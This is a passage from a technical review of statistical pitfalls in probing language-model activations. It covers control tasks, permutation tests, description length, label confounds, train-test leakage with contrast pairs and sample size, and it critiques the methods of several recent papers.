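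The formula also shows that selectivity depends on sample size. Hewitt and Liang's smallest training set had 400 sentences, so many words in the test sentences were new to the probe. This alone was enough to lower control accuracy, which explains part of the rise in selectivity. Studies with different sample sizes can therefore report different selectivities for equally flexible probes.

In AI safety, the labelled unit is usually a whole sentence, prompt or reply, and each one appears once. If every sentence gets its own random label, the test labels are unrelated to the training data, and even a lookup table of all the training sentences would score at chance on the test set. Selectivity is then accuracy on the real task minus chance, which doesn't measure the probe's capacity. Accuracy on the training set would show that the probe can memorise, but a linear probe can fit almost any labels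 when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) ran a control of this kind on models that process images and text. Their linear probe predicted which of four letters answered a question, using 191 questions and activations with 2,048 dimensions. For the control, they gave each question a random letter and repeated the five-fold cross-validation. At the point where the model produces its answer, the probe trained on the real letters scored between 48.7 and 69.1 per cent across five versions of the model, with selectivity above 25 points for all five.

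This control is too easy to beat. Zhang and colleagues drew the random letters with equal probability, so chance was 25 per cent, but 71 of the 191 real answers were A. A probe that ignored the activations and always answered A would score 37 per cent on the real answers, for a selectivity of about 12 points. At an earlier point in the computation, four of the five probes scored below 37 per cent. Always answering A would have been a more informative baseline than random labels.

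Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used fresh random labels to answer a different objection, that probes might easily separate any two sets of inputs. Their probes could tell whether a model had received a real image or a black one with at least 0.99 accuracy. When they split 1,000 activations from real images into two random halves, the probes' accuracy, averaged over layers, was between 0.478 and 0.486 in three models. But two random halves come from the same distribution, so no probe could have done better than chance on held-out examples. Their test with noise images is more useful, because it shows that the probe does not depend on the image being black. Separating two groups of ordinary photographs, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, would test the objection directly.

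### Controls for position and common answers

Some features of prompts recur even though whole prompts rarely do. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built a control around one such feature. They had two models reason step by step about questions from 25 tasks. They then copied the activation at each token of that reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it now answered correctly. Linear probes predicted this outcome from the activation with an average AUROC of 0.836 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.796 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

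Activations from early in the reasoning are labelled successful more often than later ones, so a probe might do well just by detecting a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two controls. One gave all activations at the same position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position, which kept each position's success rate but changed which questions were labelled successful. Both controls work because the same positions, such as position 40, occur in both training and test questions, even though no question is in both sets.

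| Labels | Llama, AUROC | Qwen, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position therefore explains little of the result. The one clear failure was Qwen on a causal judgement task, where the real probe had an AUROC of 0.524, slightly worse than the probe with one random label per position.

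The probe may only be recognising easy questions, for which activations from most positions may succeed. The controls don't rule this out, because shuffling labels across questions removes the link between a question's ease and its labels, so such a probe would still beat the control. Shuffling labels among the positions within each question would test for this.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether probes can decode the answers to simple tasks, such as naming the usual colour of an object. The probe was a neural network with 1,024 hidden units, and it was scored as correct if the right answer was among its top ten predictions. Nadaf trained it on 80 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. Nadaf also trained a control probe on the same activations, with the answers shuffled among the inputs.

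On the colour task, the real probe scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in six models, and the control scored between 0.88 and 0.99. Nadaf rightly did not count the high real scores as evidence that the colour was decodable. The control revealed a weakness in the score, which is that ten guesses cover nearly all of the few common colours. The control could not measure memorising, because no test input occurred in training.

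Nadaf lists object colour in three of the models among the answers that no decoder could find. The data do not support this conclusion. A probe can get close to the maximum score while ignoring the input, so the score cannot show that information is absent. A better test would require the probe's single best guess to be correct. Nadaf's threshold for success, a selectivity of 0.05, is also very low for this task, since it corresponds to less than one of the 17 held-out objects.

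### What three null tests rule out

Besides structured controls like these, researchers compare probes with random directions and with probes trained on shuffled labels. These tests rule out different explanations, though people sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

| Null test | Explanation it can rule out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Almost any direction would do as well | Overfitting, confounded labels |
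| Shuffled labels, with every step repeated | Chance and the fitting procedure produced the accuracy | Confounded labels |
| Structured control task | The probe memorised labels for a recurring feature, such as a word or position | Other shortcuts, chance |

A random direction is an easy baseline to beat because it is not fitted to the data. In the earlier Gaussian example, with ‖μ‖ = 2 and 4,096 dimensions, random directions classify about 51 per cent of examples correctly on average, even if one picks the better sign for each. The difference-of-means probe scores 98 per cent on its own 1,000 training examples even without a signal. Anyone who compared these two figures would see a large effect even when there is none.

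Random directions are more useful as a warning that the classes differ in something as conspicuous as their format. That is probably the case if random directions do well on real activations, because for them to average 75 per cent in this example, ‖μ‖ would have to be 64, which is 32 times as large. Random directions are also a sensible baseline for steering or deleting a direction.

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a result as good as the real one. The researcher shuffles the labels B times, refits the probe each time, and counts the number k of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels. The p-value is

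p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher must repeat every step that used them, including the choice of layer, penalty and features. The previous section described a researcher who chose 20 of 4,096 noise dimensions before splitting the data and reached about 90 per cent test accuracy on random labels. If the researcher repeats that choice for each shuffle, the shuffled probes also reach about 90 per cent and the error is obvious. If the researcher shuffles the labels only after choosing the dimensions, the shuffled probes score about 50 per cent and the original 90 per cent looks highly significant.

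The shuffle also has to preserve the structure of the data. If 50 tokens from one text share a label, they should still share one afterwards. With contrast pairs, the shuffle should flip labels within pairs.

A control that gives each example a fresh random label is one round of a permutation test, so its score has the noise of a single draw. Zhang and colleagues report that one version of the model scored 41.9 per cent at the earlier point in the computation, with a selectivity below 10 points. The control must therefore have scored more than 31.9 per cent, about two standard errors above the 25 per cent expected by chance. Averaging the scores from many shuffles would remove most of this noise, and the same shuffles would give a p-value.

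Neither random directions nor shuffled labels can replace a structured control. A tagging probe that had only memorised words would easily beat both, because the same words recur in new sentences. A probe trained on true and false statements about cities could do the same if each city appears in several statements. Giving every city one random label would show how much a probe could gain by memorising cities.

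### A conflict with random models

A control task is supposed to measure what the probe can learn by itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case in which the control task gave a different result from another test of the same thing. They trained a "prefix" of 200 artificial tokens that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, output the part of speech itself, instead of putting a classifier on top of the model. They compared this method with a logistic regression probe and a neural network, on both the trained model and a copy with random weights.

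| Method | Trained model, real tags | Trained model, random tags | Selectivity | Random model, real tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it learns the most on its own. But its accuracy on the random model is barely above the 12.6 per cent achieved by always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least. When Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random model, accuracy on random tags fell to 7.7 per cent for the prefix, 45.7 per cent for the neural network and 35.8 per cent for logistic regression. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

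Hewitt and Liang's results already showed this dependence. The same linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on random tags with ELMo's first layer and 65.2 per cent with its second, a difference they treated as a finding about the layers. Selectivity is best understood as a property of the probe and the activations together.

The random model is also a biased test of the prefix's capacity, because a prefix can act only through the model's own layers, and random layers limit what it can do. Its failure there does not show how much it could learn with the help of a trained model, where it learned three quarters of the random tags. The comparison between the two ordinary probes is also flawed, because the neural network used all of GPT-2's layers and logistic regression used only the last, so they differed in input as well as capacity.

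### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of restraining the probe at all. They argue that the aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a label T and an activation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after seeing it. A probe's expected log loss on new data equals H(T | R) plus a non-negative error that depends on how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Subtracting the log loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes structure or the probe has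 learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a "false dichotomy".

With few examples, even a linear probe can give a very loose bound on the information. One probe in the study by Zhang and colleagues was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for always answering A. But its log loss was 1.307 nats, higher than the labels' entropy of 1.267 nats, so the bound is zero. The probe had about 153 training examples in each fold for 2,048 dimensions and used scikit-learn's default penalty, so it probably assigned too much probability to its wrong answers. A stronger penalty would probably have lowered the log loss and raised the estimate without any change to the model.

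Pimentel and colleagues also point out a difficulty with their own definition. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. If every sentence produces different activations, they contain exactly as much, so by this measure a trained model is no better than the raw text. For example, the words of a statement about which country a city is in determine whether it is true, but a classifier that knows no geography cannot extract that from the text. The model may put the same information in a form that makes truth easy to read.

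Pimentel and colleagues accept that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. In the meantime, they measure how much more information the activations contain than a "control function" of them, such as one that keeps only the word's identity. For part-of-speech tags, the estimates were higher for the language model BERT than for the control in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, they were higher in all 11, but by at most 12 per cent. They conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task, because there is little doubt about the tag of most words.

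This control changes the activations, whereas Hewitt and Liang's changes the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two are equivalent as long as the control is random, and recommends using either one instead of choosing a probe by its log loss alone.

The objection by Pimentel and colleagues is sound if the question is whether activations contain any information about a property. Safety researchers usually also want to know whether a simple detector can find the property with the labels they have, which depends on the sample size, the dimensionality of the activations and the probe.

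### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed a measure that takes the number of labels into account. In their setup, two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe can predict the labels well from the activations, the message can be short. A label that the probe gave probability 0.8 takes −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32 bits to send, and one that it gave probability 0.1 takes 3.3 bits.

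To decode the message, the receiver needs the same probe as the sender. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, which takes one bit per label if there are two equally common classes. Both people then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain after every block on all the labels sent so far. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

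Suppose that there are 800 labels and that the probe learns faster from layer A than from layer B:

| Labels sent | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.3 | 120 |
| All | | 350 | | 480 |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 800 bits. On the last block, the probes do equally well on both layers, so comparing the final probes would show no difference. The description length, which in effect adds up the log loss along a learning curve, is 130 bits shorter for layer A because the probe needed fewer examples to find the property there.

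Description length also accounts for memorising without a separate control task. If each example has a fresh random binary label, no probe can bring the average code length below one bit per label, even if it fits every label it has already seen. Random tags for words are a little easier to send because words recur, but the message must still contain each distinct word's tag once. With 45 equally likely tags, that takes about 5.5 bits per distinct word, or about 55,000 bits for a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

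Description length still depends on the researcher's choice of the total number of labels, the size of the blocks and the regularisation penalty. The penalty matters most in the early blocks, when there are few examples per dimension. If it is too weak, the probe may give some correct labels a probability of 0.001, and each of these adds about 10 bits to the description length. Researchers should therefore tune the penalty on the labels already sent, and use the same rule for every layer or model they compare.

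### A perfect score from three datasets

All these methods assume that the label stands for the property of interest. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show how badly this assumption can fail. They collected 750 questions, 250 each on deduction, induction and abduction (finding the best explanation for an observation). They ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 5,120 dimensions on the questions and trained a linear probe to predict the type of reasoning from the last token of the prompt.

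At layer 32 of 40, the probe reached 100 per cent accuracy in cross-validation. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave p < 0.0002, about the smallest value possible with that many shuffles. But all the deductive questions came from one dataset, all the inductive ones from another and all the abductive ones from a third. Labelling the questions by reasoning type was therefore the same as labelling them by source, so these results can't show which of the two the probe detected.

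The datasets differ in many ways unrelated to reasoning. The deductive questions come with a passage of text, the inductive ones are about science, and the abductive ones have two possible answers instead of four. When Sahoo and colleagues left out the abductive questions, so that every question had four options, the probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options was not the only difference it could use. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3 per cent. This looks like a mistake, because such a classifier could identify every abductive question and guess between the other two types, scoring about 67 per cent.

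None of the methods in this section would have detected the problem. Shuffling breaks the link between activations and source as well as the one between activations and reasoning type. Giving each question its own random label would have produced a selectivity of about 67 points. The description length would have been short, because format is easy to learn from a few examples.

Sahoo and colleagues next tried to remove the influence of format. They used ridge regression to predict each activation from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction from the activation. A new probe on the residuals scored about 33.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for chance. They conclude that format explains the whole separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

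The drop to chance does not support that conclusion. Because source and reasoning type are the same variable, regressing out the source also regresses out the label. Subtracting the prediction makes the average activations of the three classes almost equal, so a linear probe can no longer separate them. Accuracy would also fall to chance if the model did represent the three types of reasoning differently, or if one took truth or any other property and subtracted everything that its label predicts. The result shows that the label is completely confounded with the source, but leaves open whether the activations contain a signal for reasoning.

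Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine signal. They suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and the response length. This would avoid subtracting the label directly, but the topics and vocabulary of the three datasets would still differ.

Their other evidence is also weaker than they suggest. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description matched the intended type in 42.5 per cent of cases. With several hundred questions, this is about five standard errors above chance, although they call it near random. In a steering experiment, moving activations from one type towards another corrected 40.0 per cent of wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions (p = 0.286). The experiment used at most 15 questions, so it could have missed a substantial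 effect.

Better data would break the link between source and label. Researchers could look for all three types of reasoning within one dataset, where the questions share a format. Or they could collect several datasets for each type, train the probe on some and test it on the others. If accuracy stayed high on the unseen datasets, the format of any single dataset could not explain it.

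## Paired examples and leakage between training and test data

Contrast pairs help avoid the confounding that spoiled the study of reasoning types, because both classes share a source, a topic and a format. They also make it easy to split the data wrongly. If one text of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe's held-out accuracy can be as high as 85 per cent or as low as 10 per cent even when the activations contain no information about the label.

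### Why researchers use contrast pairs

Let the activations of the two texts in a pair be

x⁺ = c + μ + e⁺ and x⁻ = c − μ + e⁻,

where c is the content they share, μ is the effect of the label, and e⁺ and e⁻ are the remaining differences. Subtracting one from the other gives 2μ + e⁺ − e⁻, so the shared content cancels however large it is.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows this with the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". Translating either prompt's activation at an intermediate layer into the model's vocabulary gives mostly common words such as "not" and "made". Translating the difference between the two activations gives food words in one direction and animal words in the other.

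A single difference also contains everything else that distinguishes the two texts, so researchers average over many pairs. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) uses about 250 pairs of sentences per concept, and the sentences in each pair share a topic and register. Several language models wrote the candidates, and a pair stayed in the dataset only if the models agreed on its labels. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) pairs arithmetic conversations that are identical except for one earlier answer, which is right in one and wrong in the other. A probe for errors could not do well on these pairs just by recognising difficult problems, but it could still pick up surface cues, because the digits, units or size of a wrong number can reveal the label.

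Pairing also makes the label's direction easier to estimate. In the Gaussian example, suppose shared content accounts for a fraction q of the variance in every direction. If a difference-of-means probe trains on n texts in complete pairs, its estimation error has variance (1 − q)/n in each direction instead of 1/n. With ‖μ‖ = 2, 4,096 dimensions and q = 0.9, a probe trained on 500 pairs would classify 97 per cent of new texts correctly, the same as a probe trained on 10,000 unrelated texts.

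### How many independent examples a paired dataset contains

This gain depends on the label having the same effect in every pair. If the effect varies with the topic, 200 pairs provide only 200 topics to average over, so they count as 200 independent units, not 400, for any claim about new topics. Baygin and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, in which 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 units if the classifier is meant for new people.

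Tokens from one reply are even less independent than the texts in a pair. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction for the precision of an average:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows from each unit, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same unit. Suppose that a researcher tests a probe on 50 tokens from each of 200 replies, and that ρ = 0.5. The 10,000 rows are then worth about 392 independent ones. Taking more tokens from each reply would hardly help, because n_eff cannot exceed 200/ρ, which is 400.

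The correction can be large even when the correlation is small. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of only 0.171, but this reduced the effective sample size to about 1,716. The published confidence intervals were calculated as if the responses were independent, which made them about 2.3 times too narrow.

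If tokens from one reply are in both the training and the test set, the measured accuracy is biased, and correcting the error bars does not fix that.

### How a partner in the training set changes the test score

The Gaussian example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose that the label has no effect (μ = 0) and that the two texts in each pair have identical activations, with variance 1 in each of the d dimensions. A difference-of-means probe trains on n texts, half from each class and all from different pairs. Its direction is

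w = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Suppose a test text has activation x and label y, and its partner in the training set has the same activation and the label −y. The partner added −yx/n to w, so it contributes −y‖x‖²/n to the test score w·x. Because ‖x‖² is close to d, this is about −y·d/n, which pushes the score towards the wrong label.

The other training texts are unrelated to x. Each contributes a random amount with variance of about d/n², and together they have a standard deviation of about √(d/n). The probe therefore misclassifies the text with probability

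Φ( (d/n) / √(d/n) ) = Φ( √(d/n) ).

For d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, this is Φ(2.02), or 98 per cent. It equals the same probe's accuracy on its training data when there is no signal, because the test text is in effect a training example with its label reversed.

The bias has the opposite sign if the probe is trained on differences between activations. Researchers often turn each pair into two rows, the difference Δ = x⁺ − x⁻ with the label +1 and its negation −Δ with the label −1. Multiplying either row by its label gives Δ, so either one adds Δ/n to w. If +Δ is in the training set and −Δ is in the test set, the training row contributes −‖Δ‖²/n to the test score, which favours the correct label, −1. The ratio of this contribution to the noise is the same as before, so the probe classifies the test row correctly with probability Φ(√(d/n)), again 98 per cent.

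If a random split by row puts 80 per cent of the rows in the training set, about 80 per cent of the test rows have a partner there. The other test rows are paired with each other, and some pairs are entirely in the training set.

- For single texts, pairs entirely in the training set cancel out of w. With less noise, the probe gets nearly every leaked text wrong. It gets half of the others right, so overall accuracy is about 10 per cent.
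- For difference rows, pairs entirely in the training set count twice and add noise. The probe gets about 93 per cent of leaked rows right and half of the others, so overall accuracy is about 85 per cent.

A training example related to a test example raises accuracy if the two have the same label and lowers it if they have opposite labels. Contrast pairs are unusual because their labels always differ. Repeated attempts at one question, or many tokens from one reply, usually share a label, so leakage makes the probe look better than it is.

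### A preference probe with two wrong results

Both kinds of error occurred in Kirin's (2026) *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, which trained linear probes to predict which of two replies people had preferred. The activations came from Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each text through the same layers four times. The texts in a pair were identical except for the final reply in the conversation.

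The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported an accuracy of 84.5 per cent for a probe on differences between replies and 21.75 per cent for a probe on single replies. Kirin treated the low figure as a major finding. It seemed to show that the model represents preference as a comparison between two replies rather than as a property of each one.

Kirin had split both datasets by row, so the difference probe was tested on the exact negations of rows it had trained on. Swapping the two replies always reverses the probe's score. The paper had presented this symmetry as a safeguard, but it allowed the probe to score the negated rows correctly. For single replies, 74 per cent of the test set had a partner in the training set. If the probe classified the other 26 per cent about as well as it does on a clean split, it must have been right on only about 10 per cent of the leaked replies.

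| Probe | Split by row (April) | Split by pair (July) | Split by pair, truncation corrected (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between replies | 84.5% | 56.5% | 60.6–61.5% |
| Single reply | 21.75% | 54.2% | 54.3–54.9% |

The last column gives two figures, the first for all four passes through the layers and the second for the last pass alone. When both probes ranked the same pairs, the gap between them was only 1.3 percentage points for all passes and 0.7 for the last pass, and the 0.7-point gap was indistinguishable from zero. A probe that always picked the longer reply would have been right on 52.9 per cent of pairs, so even the corrected result for differences is modest.

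The corrected July figure of 56.5 per cent was itself too low. The software kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, but the replies that differed were at the end. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and another 34 were identical to begin with. For these 649 pairs, the difference and the probe's score were both exactly zero, which the code counted as an error. Giving these ties half credit raises the result to 60.6 per cent. Separately, a larger network in the same study fell from 95.2 to about 65 per cent because it favoured whichever reply came first.

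### Conclusions that depend on the split

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found the same below-chance pattern in probes for conflicts between a text and what the model learned in training. The probes' training data came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the correct answer in a passage with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. Each example appears once with the conflict and once without it. Yen used 852 activations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, about one for every four dimensions. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244 when a random split separated the two versions of an example and 0.56 when both versions stayed on the same side of the split.

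Yen warns against using accuracy from a leaky split to choose a layer. In the Gaussian example, leakage does more harm when the two versions have similar activations and the signal is weak. Similarity and signal strength both vary from layer to layer, so a layer could have the highest accuracy because it represents the two versions less alike, even if it represents the conflict no better. Yen's leaky split selected layer 20, which still had a mean accuracy of 0.88 on clean splits, close to the best of any layer. The leak may not have changed the choice much there, but a leaky split might not choose as well in other datasets.

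Leakage can also change a conclusion without producing a suspiciously high accuracy. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would lead to a correct answer. They asked whether the probe missed more errors when a single step had made the solution unrecoverable than when another attempt could still succeed. They decided in advance that only a difference in miss rates above 0.08 would count as an effect. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.037 when they split the data by problem, but it rose above the threshold, to 0.085, when they split by attempt, which let attempts at the same problem appear in both the training and test data.

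### When leakage makes little difference

In other studies, preventing this leakage hardly changes the result. Goel and colleagues first trained their error probes with ordinary cross-validation, which could put versions of the same arithmetic problem in both the training and test sets. They then held out whole problems. Across five model variants, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.99 with both methods and differed by at most 0.003. Four of the five estimates were slightly higher when whole problems were held out.

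Adding a signal to the earlier calculation helps to explain such results. If the label shifts the activations by μ and the partners share all their other content, the accuracy on a leaked text is about

Φ( (‖μ‖² − d/n) / √(‖μ‖² + d/n) ).

Leakage subtracts d/n from the signal ‖μ‖² in the numerator. The table compares leaked texts with texts from new pairs for 4,096 dimensions. As before, each training text comes from a different pair.

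| Signal (‖μ‖) | Training texts (n) | Accuracy, new pairs | Accuracy, leaked texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 92% | 49% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 97% | 96% |
| 5 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Leakage is therefore harmless if the signal is strong enough or if there are many examples per dimension. It also does less harm if the activations vary mainly along a few directions. If the variances along the principal directions are vⱼ, then (Σⱼ vⱼ)²/Σⱼ vⱼ² replaces d in the formula for the no-signal case. If the activations vary equally along 100 directions and hardly vary along the rest, this quantity is about 100, and the chance of misclassifying a leaked text falls from 98 to 62 per cent.

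A strong signal probably explains Goel and colleagues' result. A large number of examples cannot, because their whole dataset had only 1,400 conversations and their models had between 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions. Their design also helped, because each problem supplied two versions with an error and one without. A conversation with an error could have one related example of each label in the training set, and the effects of those two examples would partly cancel. An AUROC this close to 1 also leaves little room for leakage to raise it.

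*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar check on a harder task. Its probes predict what a model does with an error inserted into its reasoning, such as correcting it or carrying it forward. Keeping all continuations of a question in the same fold changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on every task. The paper concludes that the probes detect behaviour and not features of particular questions. The check supports this conclusion, but the probes could still rely on features that many questions share, such as their format.

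Leakage that is harmless for one result from a dataset can still inflate another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) studied how well a small pilot predicts a language model's results on mathematics problems. Switching from a leaky split to a clean one left the results for one attempt per problem unchanged to two decimal places, but made the results for 16 attempts worse.

### How to split paired data

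The most important remedy is to split the data by the unit that generated the rows. For contrast pairs, that unit is the pair. For tokens, it is the reply, or the pair if the replies are paired. If several pairs come from one source question, the unit is that question. The same rule applies within the training set when researchers choose a penalty or a layer by cross-validation.

The right unit to split by is not always obvious. The mathematics problems in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* came from templates at three levels of difficulty, and the first analysis split the templates separately at each level. No template was on both sides of the split, but the templates at all three levels came from the same 100 original questions. Across 20 random splits, between 28 and 37 of the pilot's original questions were also in the held-out data, through templates at another level.

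Researchers should then count the units that occur in both the training and test data, and stop if there are any. In a companion paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Kirin performs this check in code and also calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole questions rather than single answers. For paired texts, counting identical inputs is also worthwhile, since it would have revealed the truncation problem.

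*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning each unit to training or test data by a hash, a fixed function of the unit's identifier. A random shuffle with a fixed seed gives different assignments when the dataset grows, so old training examples can end up in the new test set unnoticed. The paper also warns that balancing topics does not fix leakage. In its dataset of homepages, balancing removed the link between topic and label, but versions of the same page still appeared in both training and test data.

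Stable results across repeated splits don't rule out leakage, as the example of selecting features before splitting showed. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), accuracy generally varied less between runs with a split by answer than with a split by question, but that is not a reason to prefer the split by answer.

Even on a clean split, a probe for false answers can also rely on question difficulty. The same paper checks for this with a within-question AUROC, which compares correct answers only with false answers to the same question. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets exactly 0.5 on this measure, however well it separates easy questions from hard ones.

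### Testing the split on invented data

*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes a general way to find such faults by running the whole analysis on data where the right answer is known. In its main example, a brain imaging study has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement depends only on the order and is 10 for every first trial and 20 for every second, so A and B have the same average.

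Cross-validation nevertheless gives an accuracy of 0 per cent. Suppose the held-out run has A first. In the other three runs, A comes first once and second twice, so its average is 16.7 and that of B is 13.3. The classifier learns that higher values mean A and gets both held-out trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, because most of the remaining runs have the opposite order. Holding out two runs at a time, one in each order, brings accuracy back to 50 per cent. Görgen and colleagues mention that a split can also break a balanced design by separating patients from their matched controls.

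To test a split of contrast pairs for leakage, a researcher could replace the activations with random vectors, using the same vector for both texts in a pair. These vectors contain no information about the label, so the average accuracy should be 50 per cent. A row-level split of about 1,000 of these vectors in 4,096 dimensions would give about 10 per cent. The test takes minutes and doesn't need the language model. It would also make researchers less likely to mistake a faulty split for an inverted representation when accuracy is far below chance.

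### Permutation tests for pairs

A permutation test that flips labels within pairs swaps the two labels in each pair with probability one half. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) applies the same flip to all duplicate rows from a pair. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination using sets of matched cases, proves that shuffling labels within each set gives an exact test. Shuffling across sets would destroy the dependence between matched cases.

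Flipping the labels within pairs would probably have exposed both of Kirin's leaks. After a flip, the two texts in a pair still have opposite labels, so the leakage works as before. In the Gaussian example with a row-level split, the flipped datasets would average about 10 per cent for single texts and 85 per cent for differences, the same as the original data, which would show that the procedure produced both the low and the high accuracies. If the researcher instead shuffled the labels across all rows, partners would no longer reliably have opposite labels and the average would return to 50 per cent, so both leaked results would look highly significant.

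*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) refits its probe for each of 1,000 permutations within groups of related scenarios. In the test that also uses the data to choose the regularisation penalty, it chooses the penalty again for each permutation.

Very small sets of pairs cannot give a significant result. With F pairs there are 2^F ways to flip the labels, and flipping all of them reverses the probe without changing its accuracy. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/2^F, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.008 for eight. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) derives the same limit for a two-sided test on paired differences. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* requires at least eight distinct pairs and otherwise records the result as not testable.

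Comparing two fitted probes on the same test pairs is simpler, because it needs no refitting. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two probes' results on pair i. If the probes are equally good, the sign of each difference is arbitrary. The researcher can therefore repeatedly multiply each dᵢ by a random sign and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 random sets of signs for such tests, with one difference for each independent cluster of data.

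### Holding out whole templates or topics

Splitting by pair prevents a probe from using what it learned about one text to classify its partner, but not from using a cue that recurs in every pair. If all the false statements in a dataset contain the word "not", a probe that detects that word will do well on new pairs and pass the permutation test. To find out whether this has happened, researchers need to hold out whole templates or topics, including some in which the cue is absent or goes with the opposite label.

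Goel and colleagues held out whole problems, but the same templates could still occur in both the training and test sets, because all 500 problems came from 12 template functions that filled in different numbers. Training on 11 templates and testing on the remaining one, in turn for each template, would show whether the probe depends on the templates' wording.

They did hold out whole types of error. Their dataset had five, including answers that were too high by one and answers that were ten times too large. Probes trained on four of the types detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 for every type and model. This is better evidence of a general response to errors than the grouped cross-validation provides, because the training data contained no errors of the type being tested. But all five types occurred in the same templated arithmetic, so the result does not show that the probe would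 detect mistakes in other kinds of text.

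## Small test sets and the choice of the best layer

Even with a clean split between training and test data, a reported accuracy is an estimate. With 100 test examples, a probe that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. If a researcher tests 40 layers and reports the best one, guessing alone can produce an accuracy of about 61 per cent.

### The sampling error of accuracy and AUROC

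If a probe's true accuracy is p, its accuracy on m independent test examples has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/m).

For a probe with true accuracy p = 0.5 and a test set of m = 100 examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent range is about two standard errors either way, or 40 to 60 per cent. With 1,000 examples, the range is 47 to 53 per cent. Here m counts independent units, so each contrast pair counts once.

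The precision of an AUROC depends on the size of both classes. For a probe without any signal, m₊ positive and m₋ negative test examples give a standard error of

√((m₊ + m₋ + 1)/(12 m₊m₋)).

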